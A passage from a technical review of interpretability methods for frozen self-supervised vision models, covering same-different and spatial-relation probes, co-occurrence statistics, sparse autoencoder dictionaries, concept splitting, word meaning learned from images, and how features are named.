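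A two-dimensional example shows why the rotation is needed. Suppose colour lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and shape along (−0.8, 0.6). A base token of (−0.2, 1.4) then has a colour value of 1 and a shape value of 1, and a source token of (2, 1) has a colour value of 2 and a shape value of −1. Copying only the colour value from the source to the base gives 2 for colour and 1 for shape, which rotates back to (0.4, 2.2). This changes both of the base token's original numbers but leaves its shape value at 1. Copying either of the source token's original numbers directly would have changed both colour and shape.

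The search adjusts R and m on 2,000 pairs of images to make the swap change the answer as often as possible, while the model's weights stay fixed. The second image must have the same answer as the first, because copying the model's verdict from one "different" image to another could never produce "same". As a control, the researchers copied from the wrong object in the second image, and this changed answers no more often than chance.

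In CLIP and DINOv2, the search found separate directions for colour and shape in the early layers. From layer 5 onwards in CLIP, changing the object tokens no longer worked, presumably because the model had already used them for the comparison. The other models separated the two properties less clearly.

### How abstract is the comparison?

Lepori and colleagues used those directions to give objects colours or shapes that the model had never seen. For an image whose objects differed only in colour, they wrote the same new vector into the colour coordinates of both objects and checked whether the model's answer became "same". They also tested the reverse, writing two different new vectors into a matching pair to see whether the answer became "different".

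The comparison worked well on sums of two real colour or shape vectors and less well on averages of two. It had limited success on vectors for which the researchers sampled each coordinate from the observed range, and it failed on random noise. The model therefore did more than memorise which objects match, but its comparison still depended on the content. Noise may be too harsh a test, since it may have a scale and pattern that the later layers never receive.

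Match-to-sample allows a more direct test of abstraction, because the model should first classify each pair as "same" or "different". A linear probe on a pair's tokens could decode this intermediate classification almost perfectly from layer 5 of CLIP onwards. The probe also supplies one direction for "same" and another for "different". At layer 5, adding the "different" direction to a matching pair reliably changed the model's final answer, whatever the objects looked like. Adding the direction for the relation a pair already had made little difference. A random direction of the same length would have been a stricter control, because strengthening a correct classification should not change the answer anyway.

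Deeper in the network, the probe could still accurately decode the judgement from those tokens, but changing it there no longer had an effect. The intervention also worked on DINOv2, but much less well on DINO, MAE and the ImageNet model.

### Can the search find something the model does not use?

Because distributed alignment search trains its rotation to change the model's answers, it might find a mechanism that the model never normally uses. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any network to any algorithm. One of their test tasks had the same logic as match-to-sample, with lists of numbers in place of pictures. A complex non-linear mapping made over 80% of the swaps succeed in an untrained network with random weights.

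Lepori and colleagues used only rotations, so this proof does not cover their experiment. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that mappings barely more flexible than rotations can also mislead in language models. Their mappings linked a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that steers the output. In one case, the mapping made it look as though the gender of a sentence's subject decides whether the next verb is singular or plural. In another, the mapping picked out a two-dimensional part of the vectors that controlled carrying the one in addition. Deleting that part lowered accuracy on sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model's addition hardly depended on it.

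The simplest version of this problem cannot explain the colour swaps. A brown vector has to produce "same" beside a brown object and "different" beside an orange one, so a direction that pushes the answer one way would fail half the time. In a subtler version, the search could still read colour from an unused direction and write it into the one the model compares. The model would then still compare colours, but the search would have identified the wrong place where the model stores them. Deleting the colour coordinates and measuring the loss of accuracy, as *Parasite Features* did for addition, would help rule this out.

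### What fine-tuning may have added

The greater limitation for interpreting self-supervised models is that every model in the experiment had already been fine-tuned on the task, so its weights were no longer those of DINOv2 or CLIP. The randomly initialised model failed, which shows that pretraining contributed something, but fine-tuning could have produced the separate colour directions and the signal for "same".

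In an earlier experiment, reported in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned copies of one CLIP model on different kinds of objects. The copy trained on black outlines called squiggles scored at least 96.7% on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects. A copy trained on coloured, textured shapes scored 100% on the photographs but 50.0% (chance) on squiggles. Since both copies started from the same weights, what they learned to treat as "same" depended at least partly on the fine-tuning.

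Results on frozen models are mixed. Tartaglini and colleagues also trained linear probes on frozen CLIP's image vectors and reached 80% to 100% accuracy, depending on the type of object. But in *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (2025), frozen CLIP chose the right description of how objects relate only 56.6% of the time, and fine-tuning raised this to 99.3%. Fine-tuning may have added new information or made existing information easier to match with text.

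*Intuition Vectors from Pretrained Representations Steer Diffusion-Based Reasoning* (2026) tests self-supervised models without fine-tuning or a trained probe. It uses 794 puzzles, each with a hidden rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. For each pair of grids, it subtracts the frozen model's vector for the first grid from its vector for the second, then assigns the result to the puzzle whose average difference vector is nearest. This identified the correct puzzle for 87.2% of pairs with DINOv3 and 86.9% with MAE, compared with 43.9% with raw pixels and 38.3% with an untrained transformer.

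The frozen vectors therefore capture how one image differs from another consistently across examples. But this is a relation between two images, and a model could capture it without encoding how two dogs in one image compare. Similarity between whole scenes seems harder to capture. *Relational Visual Similarity* (2025) trained CLIP and DINO on captions that leave out what the objects are. This improved their ability to match images by structure, but a model with a language component still did better.

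A stricter version of match-to-sample would help to settle what frozen models represent. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) tests vision-language models with two candidate scenes, one that repeats objects from the sample scenes and one that shows the samples' relation with a new shape and, where possible, new colours and sizes. If a frozen DINOv2 placed the second candidate closer to the samples, that would be good evidence that it represents the relation independently of the objects.

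### Left, right, front and back

The spatial relation between two objects also depends on the viewpoint. When two dogs are on a lawn, the one on the photographer's left is on the right for a person facing the camera from the far side. *SpaRRTa* (Kargin, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests frozen models on spatial relations from both the camera's viewpoint and that of a person in the scene.

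Each image contains a source object such as a tree, a target such as a car, and a person. A game engine renders all three in one of five settings, including a forest, a desert and a city. The task is to determine whether the target lies to the left, right, front or back of the source. The front direction points from the camera to the source in the viewer-centred version, and from the person to the source in the object-centred version. The generator discards scenes in which the target lies within 15° of a diagonal between two answers, which leaves a 60° range for each answer.

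Kargin and colleagues trained a separate probe for each set of three objects and tested it on new arrangements of the same objects. They compared three probing heads, which differ in how they combine the patch tokens x_i before a linear classifier:

- The linear head takes the plain average of all the tokens.
- The single-map head learns a weight a_i for each patch and uses Σ a_i x_i, so it can ignore the background.
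- The four-query head makes four such weighted sums with different weights, so it can pick out several objects separately.

The table gives the accuracy of Base-sized models, averaged over the five settings. Guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

| Model | Camera: linear | Camera: single map | Camera: four queries | Person: linear | Person: single map | Person: four queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
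| DINO | 59.6% | 87.1% | 88.6% | 49.1% | 61.9% | 63.7% |
| DINOv2 | 60.5% | 88.1% | 93.2% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 69.7% |
| DINOv3 | 63.6% | 84.8% | 94.4% | 49.6% | 61.3% | 70.7% |
| MAE | 59.9% | 84.9% | 92.6% | 42.6% | 64.5% | 70.7% |
| CLIP | 41.3% | 59.5% | 63.5% | 37.0% | 51.4% | 53.4% |

CLIP was the only model to pass the realistic test of sameness, but it does worst here, so it is too broad to say that any of these models "understands relations". MAE, which did badly with same-object probes, is close to DINOv3 when the head has four queries.

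The choice of head can reverse a comparison between models. VGGT is a Large model that started from DINOv2's weights and learned from labelled three-dimensional data. On viewer-centred questions, the linear head scored 69.7% with the original DINOv2 model and 56.0% with VGGT, while the four-query head scored 95.2% with DINOv2 and 96.2% with VGGT. Training on geometry had mainly made the model's spatial information harder to read from an average of the patches, but someone who used only the linear head would conclude that the training had damaged that information.

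Kargin and colleagues used the four-query head on the Large models and found that accuracy rose through the network, peaked at layers 18 to 20 of 24, and fell slightly by the end. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that patch coordinates became much harder to read at layer 21 of DINOv2-Large.

### What the trained head contributes

A high score with the four-query head does not show that the frozen tokens contain the relation "left of", because the head could work out the relation from what each object is and where it is. Suppose one query selects the tree and another selects the car. If each token contains its position in the image, the classifier can subtract one horizontal position from the other and answer "left".

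The trained heads' attention maps support this account. In viewer-centred questions, the queries tended to divide between the source and target. In object-centred questions, they often covered the person as well.

The advantage of these heads depends much more on being able to select patches than on the size of the classifier. The single-map head has only 769 more parameters than the linear head, which has 4,612, yet it raised DINOv2's viewer-centred score by 27.6 points. The four-query head, with 77,380 parameters, raised it by another 5.1 points.

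The scenes may also allow a shortcut. The generator turns the camera towards the centre of the group of objects, so a car in the left half of the frame will usually be to the left of the tree. A head that used only the car's position could then get many viewer-centred questions right. A probe that receives only the target's position in the frame would be a useful control. The main comparison of 13 models also lacks an untrained model, which would show how much a head can do with patch positions and raw appearance.

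The lower object-centred scores are not clear evidence that the representations lack a person's viewpoint either. In the desert scenes, raising the image size from 224 to 518 pixels a side increased DINOv2-Large's object-centred score from 70.3% to 80.0%, while its viewer-centred score rose by only one point, so part of the difficulty seems to be seeing fine detail. The head also needs many examples, and accuracy was still rising as Kargin and colleagues added training images.

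A trained head transfers only partly to new objects. Kargin and colleagues trained one on scenes with a camel, a cactus and a person, then replaced the cactus with a barrel and used a different person. After training on 25 new images, the DINOv2-Large head scored 82.0% on viewer-centred questions, about the same as a fresh head trained on 500. On object-centred questions, it reached only 55.0% even after 500 new images.

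### Synthetic scenes or photographs

Synthetic scenes are the better place to start because the interpreter can vary one thing at a time. Photographers choose their angles and subjects, so a probe trained on natural photographs could learn that riders are above horses without encoding "above". Generated scenes can balance out such patterns and provide as many exact labels as probes need. They can also introduce patterns of their own, as the camera in SpaRRTa shows.

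To check how far their results extend beyond rendered scenes, Kargin and colleagues took 1,000 photographs of three Lego objects and asked object-centred questions about them. They compared heads trained first on the rendered scenes and then on the photographs with heads trained only on the photographs. Training on rendered scenes first raised MAE's score from 44.0% to 66.1% and DINOv3's from 50.5% to 63.5%, but DINO's fell from 63.3% to 61.9%. With only about 100 photographs in the test set, a score of 60% is uncertain by roughly 10 points either way. The gain for MAE is still convincing, but the best models' scores are too close to rank them reliably.

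It is therefore sensible to choose the layer and probing head on synthetic scenes, then use the same ones on photographs. For the two dogs, the interpreter could collect photographs in which a brown dog stands to the left or right of a white one, and crop each so that the brown dog is always in the same place. The brown dog's position then does not indicate which side it is on, so a probe has to use the white dog to predict the relation correctly.

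## Reading relations between concepts across many images

A single photograph can show that a brown dog stands to the left of a white one, but it takes many to show that dogs tend to appear on lawns, that wheels usually appear with cars, or that spaniels and terriers are both kinds of dog. To find such relations in a frozen model, an interpreter can count how often two visual words or dictionary atoms are active together, or compare the vectors that define them. These methods often give different results, and both depend on how the interpreter built the entities.

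### Counting which concepts occur together

Suppose an interpreter has one visual word for wheels and another for cars, and notes which of them appear in each of 1,000 street photographs. In this hypothetical example, the counts are:

| | Car | No car | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wheel** | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| **No wheel** | 205 | 695 | 900 |
| **Total** | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The conditional probability of B given A is the share of images with A that also contain B:

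P(B | A) = n(A and B) / n(A)

Here P(car | wheel) is 95/100, or 0.95, so a wheel almost always implies a car. The reverse does not hold, as P(wheel | car) is 95/300, or 0.32, perhaps because many cars are too far away or too well hidden for their wheels to be detected.

A high conditional probability may only mean that B is common. If a visual word for sky appeared in 95% of the photographs, P(sky | wheel) would be about 0.95 even if sky had nothing to do with wheels. Lift corrects for this by dividing by the overall frequency of B:

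lift(A, B) = P(A and B) / (P(A) P(B)) = P(B | A) / P(B)

For wheels and cars the lift is 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, so they occur together roughly three times as often as they would if they were independent. For wheels and sky it is 1. A lift below 1 means that two concepts occur together less often than they would if they were independent, and 0 means that they never occur together. Lift is the same in both directions, so the interpreter still needs the conditional probabilities to see which concept implies which. The logarithm of lift is called pointwise mutual information.

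Rare concepts can have a very high lift by chance. If two atoms are each active in only one of the 1,000 photographs, and it happens to be the same one, their lift is 1,000. Ignoring pairs below some minimum count is therefore sensible.

Neither measure identifies the kind of relation. P(road | wheel) could be as high as P(car | wheel), although a wheel is part of a car and only rests on a road. The counts also reflect the choice of photographs. In photographs of bicycle races, a wheel would imply a bicycle, whatever model the interpreter was studying.

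### Visual words by analogy with language

*Visual Probing* (Oleszkiewicz, Basaj and colleagues, 2021) was an early test of whether self-supervised models respond to what usually occurs together. It adapted probing tasks from language research by treating an image as a sentence, its superpixels (small regions of similar neighbouring pixels) as words, and the pixels in each superpixel as characters.

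Superpixels, unlike words, never repeat exactly, so the researchers clustered superpixels from ImageNet into 50 visual words, using vectors from GoogLeNet, a classifier trained with labels. They first found about 18 groups of superpixels for each of the 1,000 classes, then kept the 6,000 groups that mattered most to the classifier's decisions and clustered those into the visual words. A word's context was the set of other words that often appeared in the same images.

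Since a cluster has no predefined meaning, 40 volunteers looked at examples of 20 visual words and rated how much each word depended on brightness, colour, texture, lines, shape and form. These six features come from David Marr's theory of how vision builds up from light and edges to solid objects.

The researchers then trained simple probes on the frozen vectors of four self-supervised networks (MoCo v1, SimCLR v2, BYOL and SwAV). There were five tasks:

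- **Word content:** find which of the 50 visual words an image contains.
- **Sentence length:** estimate how many different visual words it contains.
- **Character bin:** estimate how round a superpixel is and how much its colours vary.
- **Semantic odd man out:** detect whether a region near the centre came from another image.
- **Mutual word content:** find which visual words two images share, for pairs at different distances in vector space.

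The four models' areas under the curve for word content ranged from 0.793 to 0.811, although their accuracy at classifying ImageNet ranged from 60.6% to 75.3%. Words that depended on lines were easier to detect (0.847 to 0.852) than words that depended on texture (0.785 to 0.804). For 45 of the 50 words, two images tended to be closer together in vector space if they shared the word.

The odd-man-out task tests co-occurrence most directly. It had two versions, in which the inserted region belonged to a visual word that either often or rarely occurs with the one it replaced. The probes scored 0.817 to 0.857 on the first version and 0.845 to 0.878 on the second. Both versions leave an unnatural edge around the inserted region, so a probe could do fairly well without any information about context. The informative result is therefore the difference between the versions. Scores were higher on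 the second version in all four models, but only by 0.017 to 0.028. Even this difference may come partly from colour and texture, if words that rarely occur together also look less alike.

Using GoogLeNet gave all four models the same vocabulary, which made the comparison fair. It also means the visual words, and any relations counted between them, do not come from the self-supervised models.

### Relations inside a dictionary for DINOv2

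A sparse autoencoder takes its entities from the model under study. Fel and colleagues, for example, published a 32,000-atom dictionary for DINOv2 in October 2025. It reconstructs each token from only 8 atoms, yet accounts for more than 88% of the variance. They required every atom to be a weighted average of real token vectors, which makes the atoms more consistent between training runs.

Two matrices describe the relations between the dictionary's atoms. If Z is the matrix of codes and D is the matrix of atoms, ZᵀZ measures how strongly each pair of atoms is active on the same tokens, and DDᵀ measures how similar their directions are.

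Some pairs of atoms point in almost exactly opposite directions. In one pair, one atom responds to white shirts and the other to black shirts. Other pairs contrast left with right or vertical lines with horizontal ones. Fel and colleagues read each pair as the two ends of one axis. This is plausible because the dictionary's codes cannot be negative, so a quantity that runs from −1 to +1 needs a separate atom for each sign. An interpreter who looks only for high cosine similarity would miss these pairs or treat them as unrelated, although a similarity near −1 is as informative as one near +1.

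Other atoms form clusters, with more pairs of similar directions than a random dictionary would have. The clusters partly correspond to the tasks the atoms are used for. For each of classification, segmentation and depth estimation, the 100 most important atoms were more similar to one another than randomly chosen atoms were. The 50 most important atoms for segmentation all respond along the outlines of objects, and they lie close together.

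Atoms that are active together have only a weak tendency to point in similar directions. The correlation between the two tables was 0.28, which accounts for about 8% of the variation, and the researchers note that linear reconstruction may produce some positive correlation by itself. The limit of 8 atoms per token helps explain why the correlation is weak. Two atoms for slightly different shades of brown fur may be nearly parallel, but once one is active the other adds little, so a sparse code will rarely include both. Atoms for "fur" and "in shadow" could also be active on the same patch very often while pointing in unrelated directions.

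Three atoms were active across the whole dataset and marked whether a token lay on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. Such atoms appear in the same images as every other atom, so raw co-occurrence counts would make them the most connected concepts in the dictionary. Their lift with any other atom, computed over images, is 1, the value expected by chance.

### Tokens as mixtures of archetypes

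The opposite pairs, the clusters and the always-active atoms fit poorly with the idea that each concept is a separate direction, nearly at right angles to the rest. Fel and colleagues propose instead that a token adds up several mixtures. One mixture might place a patch close to "rabbit" among the animals, another close to "brown" among the colours, and a third close to "fluffy" among the textures. In symbols,

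x = Σ_{i in S} Σ_j z_ij a_ij, with z_ij ≥ 0 and Σ_j z_ij = 1

where a_ij is archetype j of group i, an extreme example such as a typical rabbit, and S is the small set of groups that the token uses. They call this the Minkowski representation hypothesis, after the mathematical name for adding sets of points together.

If the hypothesis is right, how to read the relation between two archetypes depends on whether they belong to the same group. Archetypes in the same group share a fixed total weight, so more weight on "rabbit" leaves less for "fox", while archetypes from different groups combine freely. The cosine similarity between two atoms does not show which case applies.

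Part of the argument rests on the architecture, since each attention head averages value vectors and the layer adds the heads' outputs, which automatically produces sums of mixtures. But the value vectors come from the tokens of a single image, so the architecture alone does not show that the model reuses the same archetypes across images.

The experimental evidence is also only suggestive. Most points on a straight line between two tokens lie far from any real token, while a path through neighbouring tokens stays close to the data. When the researchers rebuilt an image's tokens as mixtures of archetypes, they needed only about 10 archetypes per image to match the sparse autoencoder. That is impressive, but fitting a few archetypes to one image is easier than finding a single dictionary for all images. The archetypes also fell into groups that tended to be active together. Fel and colleagues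 call the evidence preliminary and note that other kinds of geometry could produce the same results.

Even if the hypothesis is true, the groups may be impossible to recover from one layer, because the same set of points can be a sum of simpler shapes in more than one way. For instance, a regular hexagon is the sum of either three line segments or two triangles. An interpreter who sees only the hexagon cannot tell which shapes produced it, so the researchers suggest also using attention weights and earlier layers.

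### Matching atoms to a hierarchy

"Spaniel" is nested within "dog", since every spaniel is a dog. The 1,000 ImageNet classes come from WordNet, a database of English word meanings that records such relations as a tree. In *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) tested whether atoms match branches of that tree. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder with 12,288 atoms on DINOv2's class token at each of 40 layers.

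Let C_k be the set of classes for which atom k is active. The researchers find h_k, the smallest branch of the tree that contains all of C_k, and count the ImageNet classes L(h_k) on that branch. They then compute

coverage = |C_k| / |L(h_k)|

An atom that is active for every class on its branch has a coverage of 1, but so does an atom for a single class. A second measure distinguishes the two by showing how general the concept is. It is the average number of steps from the classes in C_k up to h_k.

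At layer 24, most atoms responded either to one class or to many unrelated ones. One exception was active for 7 bird species, but its coverage was only 0.119 because their branch contains about 59 classes. By layer 36, 90 atoms each covered a whole branch of two or more classes, including whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and the group that contains sharks and rays. The paper's discussion mentions stronger alignment in early layers, which contradicts these results. In the early layers, the class token held too little information to classify images.

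Ninety atoms are less than 1% of the layer's dictionary, and a small branch is easy to cover. The whale atom, for example, responded to orcas and grey whales, but two classes can share an atom simply because they look alike, without the model representing "whale" as a category above them. A single unrelated class can also sharply lower coverage. If an atom responded to all 59 birds and one kind of lorry, the smallest shared branch might include all 1,000 classes, and coverage would drop from 1 to 0.06. A stronger test of nesting would look for a general atom together with specific ones and check that the specific atoms imply the general one, as "wheel" implies "car".

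### Similar parts and overlapping concepts

Closeness in vector space can reflect several relations at once, as a study of object parts shows. In *RATS! Patches Talk Through Registers* (June 2026), Yang, Neskovic and colleagues changed the vision transformer so that patches exchange information only through a limited number of extra tokens called registers. In each layer, registers gather information from the patches, exchange it with one another and send it back to the patches. The model is trained with DINO's loss and no part labels, but individual registers come to specialise in regions such as heads and wheels. The design encourages parts to form, while their meanings and the relations between them are read from the model after training.

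To name the parts, Yang and colleagues grouped register vectors from many images into a dictionary of entries. They then used hand-drawn part outlines to find which part each register attended to most, and named each entry by majority vote. If 82 of an entry's 100 registers attended to bird heads, it became a "bird head" entry with a purity of 0.82. Finally, they averaged the entries with the same name and compared the averages:

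| Pair of parts | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Bird body and bird head | 0.84 |
| Snake body and snake head | 0.72 |
| Bottle mouth and bottle body | 0.62 |
| Parts of snakes and parts of other reptiles | 0.42–0.53 |
| Car tyre and bicycle tyre | 0.43 |
| Bird head and head of a two-legged animal | 0.27 |

The researchers interpret the similarity values as three kinds of relation: belonging to the same object, belonging to related animals, and having the same function. Unrelated parts scored close to 0, so the values carry information, but a value alone does not show which relation holds. Car and bicycle tyres score about the same as snakes and other reptiles, and a person has to know what the parts are to call one relation "function" and the other "kinship".

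The highest values may also be inflated. Mean purity was only about 0.32 for the dictionary learned during training and 0.31 for one built by k-means, compared with 0.15 for a random baseline. If many of the registers in "bird head" entries attended to bird bodies, that alone would make the two averages similar. Leakage from the rest of the bird would also make them similar.

In *Local Concept Embeddings in the Context of Self-Supervised Learning* (2026), Paulke, Hansen and colleagues measured overlap between human-named concepts. For each concept in each image, they fitted one vector that picks out the concept's hand-drawn mask from the model's activations. Each concept becomes a cloud of vectors, one per image, so the interpreter can see whether two clouds overlap, which a single average vector per concept would hide.

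One study compared three small networks trained on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, representing roads, buildings, vegetation, cars and people as clouds of vectors. Its separability ratio divides the average distance between concepts by the average distance within them. The ratio was 5.35 for a denoising autoencoder, which learns to remove noise from images, 2.95 for Barlow Twins, which matches altered views of the same image, and 2.88 for a network that predicts where in the image a patch came from. An untrained network scored 2.52, so by this measure two of the three training methods separated the concepts only a little better than random weights. Training had a clearer benefit on the error rate when grouping the vectors by concept, which fell from 0.51 without training to 0.15 for Barlow Twins and 0 for the autoencoder.

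In the two weaker models, cars overlapped most with people. Paulke and colleagues suggest this is because cars and people often appear together. This is plausible, but they did not test it by comparing people photographed near cars with people photographed elsewhere. They also found no separate clusters within any concept, so this method gave no evidence of nesting.

### When one concept becomes several atoms

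The most serious objection to reading relations from a dictionary is that the dictionary may split one concept among several atoms. Relations between those atoms would then reflect the dictionary rather than the model.

In the wheel example, suppose the dictionary splits wheels between two atoms, one for wheels seen from the side, active in 60 photographs, and one for wheels seen at an angle, active in the other 40. If the atoms were independent, we would expect both to be active in 60 × 40 / 1,000 = 2.4 photographs. If they are never active together, their lift is 0, and an interpreter might report two concepts that exclude each other. Suppose also that 57 of the 60 photographs and 38 of the 40 contain a car. The probability of a car given either atom is still 0.95, but the probability of a wheel given a car, previously 0.32, is split into 0.19 for the side-view atom and 0.13 for the angled-view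 atom.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, explain why splitting is likely when a concept varies continuously. The vectors for such a concept may form a curve or a curved surface, which they call a manifold, instead of a single direction. A dictionary may represent the whole manifold with a small, fixed set of atoms that are active together, or it may use a separate atom for each stretch, so that the atoms exclude one another. Between these extremes, many atoms overlap irregularly, and some pairs appear to attract each other while others repel.

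To find atoms that belong together, they recorded whether each atom was active (s_i = +1) or inactive (s_i = −1) and fitted the Ising model from physics:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ_{i<j} J_ij s_i s_j + Σ_i h_i s_i)

The number h_i accounts for how often atom i is active. The coupling J_ij measures the direct link between two atoms after accounting for all the others. If wheels and roads appeared together only because both appear with cars, their lift would be high but their coupling would be close to 0. A strong coupling, whether positive or negative, can indicate that two atoms share a manifold.

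In synthetic data with 48 known shapes, the couplings recovered the correct groups. Bhalla and colleagues also tested five measures on a language model, Llama 3.1, using three atoms each for colours, days of the week and temperatures. Couplings and conditional probabilities separated the three groups most clearly, while the cosine similarity of the atoms failed to separate them. Nine atoms from a language model are little evidence on which to base advice about images, but the result agrees with the weak link between direction and co-activation in DINOv2's dictionary. A negative coupling may mean either that two things exclude each other in the world, as day and night do, or that one thing has been split between two atoms.

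Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, change the dictionary instead of repairing it afterwards. They replace single atoms with blocks of b directions:

x ≈ Σ_{g in S} z_g D_g

Here D_g holds the directions of block g, z_g holds b numbers, and S is the small set of active blocks. The length of z_g measures how strongly the concept is present, and its direction shows which version of the concept it is. For example, one block could represent wheels, with the direction of z_g representing the viewing angle. In synthetic data with known manifolds, blocks accounted for 93% to 97% of the variance of each manifold, compared with about 53% for the best-matching atom of an ordinary sparse autoencoder.

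The block study's clearest example comes from InceptionV1, an older network trained with labels. Researchers had previously found many neurons in it that each detect curves at a particular angle, and later found sparse autoencoder atoms that do the same. A single block responded to curves at every angle, and the position inside the block moved around a closed loop as the angle changed. The study concludes that the division into many detectors came from the method rather than the network. This is convincing for curves, since angle varies continuously and has no natural boundaries.

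In DINOv3, blocks used about three dimensions on average, even when they had 16 available. If that is typical, a dictionary of single directions will often need several atoms for one concept. Blocks can also merge things that people would keep apart. One block in DINOv3 contained both cabbages and cauliflowers, with a smooth transition between them. Whether this is one concept or two depends on the purpose of the interpretation.

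A second cause of splitting lies in how sparse autoencoders treat neighbouring patches. As *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* points out, the training objective stays the same if someone shuffles the patches of an image. Nothing in it favours one atom for a whole lawn over two atoms that alternate from patch to patch. Its remedy, Spatial-SAE, writes each patch's code as a smooth part s_i, which should resemble that of its neighbours, plus a local part r_i for edges and small details. Among other terms, the loss gains a penalty

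(μ/2) Σ w_ij ‖s_i − s_j‖²

where the sum runs over neighbouring patches, w_ij is the strength of each link and μ sets the overall weight of the penalty.

On DINOv2 tokens, one version of this method raised the score for matching atoms to annotated classes from 57.5 to 65.4. This score compares the best atom for each class with a probe trained on that class, so 100 would mean the atom does as well as the probe. Activity also became more consistent within regions, but this is weaker evidence than the match with human annotations because the penalty directly rewards consistency. Reconstruction became less accurate, especially of fine detail.

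When a concept is split between two atoms that alternate across patches, such as two "grass" atoms on a lawn, the atoms are never active on the same patch but appear in the same images. They therefore exclude each other at the patch level and attract each other at the image level. The atoms for a dog's ear and a dog's paw show the same pattern, so the interpreter has to look at where the atoms are active to tell the cases apart. Ears and paws occupy different places on the dog, while the two "grass" atoms would be scattered over the same lawn. If two atoms look like one concept, the interpreter can count them as one and recompute the relations. A relation that then disappears was probably an artefact.

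### Relations among written words

Written words avoid the splitting problem because the interpreter knows in advance where one unit ends and the next begins. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (October 2026), Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues tested whether DINOv3 represents relations between the meanings of words it has seen only as pixels.

They drew 1,481 words and names and 80 invented words on the same 96 photographs, varying the font, size, colour and position. Each picture had a control with the same background and a patch of scrambled texture in place of the letters. For a word w, they took the difference between the model's class tokens for the two pictures, averaged it over the backgrounds S, and subtracted the average for the whole vocabulary V:

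d_w = (1/|S|) Σ_s [f(x_s with w) − f(x_s with scrambled w)]

τ_w = d_w − (1/|V|) Σ_v d_v

The vector τ_w therefore represents what distinguishes this word from other words, with most of the background's effect removed. If the model has learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany, the vectors for "germany" and "berlin" might be close together.

Words with related meanings often look alike, as "road" and "roads" do, so a model that only compares shapes could appear to represent meaning. To guard against this, the researchers removed related word forms from the pairs meant to test meaning and checked that the remaining pairs shared about as many letters as random pairs of the same length. To test whether nouns or brands cluster by category, they sorted words into groups with similar spelling and made sure that every category was equally common in each group. Some words also had a decoy that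 differed by one letter, so the model had to place "flashlight" near "torch" despite the decoy "touch".

The table shows how often the correct word was among the ten nearest words in the vocabulary. The last column shows the share of a brand's ten nearest brands that are in its industry.

| Model | Capital of a country | Synonym | One-letter decoy | Same-industry brands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-L | 11.7% | 1.3% | 82.0% | 23.5% |
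| DINOv3-H | 60.0% | 6.0% | 60.7% | 35.1% |
| DINOv3-7B | 60.0% | 10.0% | 62.0% | 33.4% |
| DINOv2-G | 0% | 1.3% | 36.7% | 17.3% |
| CLIP-B | 55.0% | 20.0% | 85.3% | 34.3% |

An untrained transformer found 1.7% of capitals and 0.7% of synonyms, and 18.3% of its neighbouring brands shared an industry. The two largest DINOv3 models score far above this baseline and about the same as CLIP on capitals and brands, although CLIP learned from captions. The vector from a country to its capital also points in a consistent direction, as it does in representations learned from text.

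Visual similarity still strongly influences which words are close together. Both large models placed the one-letter decoy nearby at least six times as often as the synonym. For "petrol", the nearest word in DINOv3-H was "gasoline", but in DINOv3-7B it was "patrol", with "gasoline" a close second. The evidence that the models capture meaning is therefore strong for capitals and brands but much weaker for synonyms.

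Gjølbye and colleagues also compared written words with photographs of the things they name. They averaged the vectors of 50 photographs for each ImageNet class and subtracted the average over all classes. In the large DINOv3 models, the vector for the written word "tiger" tended to align with the vector for photographs of tigers, without any trained mapping between the two.

These relations plausibly come from concepts appearing together in images. A map may show both "Germany" and "Berlin", and a zoo photo may show a tiger beside a sign with its name. DINO is trained to produce similar outputs for different crops of one image, so it could learn similar representations for the two words, or for the word and the animal. Synonyms are less likely to appear in the same image, which would fit their low scores. Researchers could test this explanation by removing images of maps and labelled objects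 from a model's training data and checking whether the relations between words disappear.

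## Putting entities and relations into words

DINOv3 may place the written word "tiger" near photographs of tigers, but its patch tokens, clusters and dictionary atoms come without names. An interpreter who wants to report that one atom implies another has to call them something. Most names come from one of four sources:

| Source of the name | Input | Procedure | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
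| Strongest images | The pictures in which the entity is most active | A person looks for what they share and describes it | Naming the main object when the entity responds to a part, a texture or the background |
| Labelled attributes | Pictures with human labels or outlines | The interpreter picks the label that best matches the entity's activity | Forcing the entity into the nearest label on the list |
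| Text embeddings | The strongest images and a long list of words | CLIP encodes both, and the nearest word becomes the name | Picking a word that suits the whole picture but not the entity |
| Language model | Captions, pictures or measurements | The model writes a description | Fluent text that the input does not support |

If an atom is active on dogs' ears, the pictures in which it is most active will all show dogs. A person may well name it "dog" unless a heatmap shows where in each picture it is active. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, a feature that "stingray's bulging eyes" describes better than "stingray". The pictures with the strongest activity are also an extreme sample, so a name that fits them may not fit those in which the atom is less active.

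Olson and colleagues used labelled attributes when they matched atoms to branches of WordNet. Network Dissection, an older example from 2017, compared single units in four networks against hand-drawn masks for a fixed set of concepts. Colin and colleagues object that the method can find only concepts in that set, and that a unit can match a label without being easy for people to understand.

CLIP-Dissect gives each neuron the word from a large vocabulary that CLIP places closest to it. DINO has no text space, so a word found this way depends on how CLIP represents the images as well as on DINO. CLIP's similarity scores also need a baseline. In the study by Colin and colleagues, scores between descriptions and image crops ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, and mismatched pairs averaged 0.19.

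A language model can write a full-sentence description that is convincing but may still be wrong. When researchers had GPT-4 explain neurons in language models, they therefore scored each explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activity on new inputs. The same check works for names from any source.

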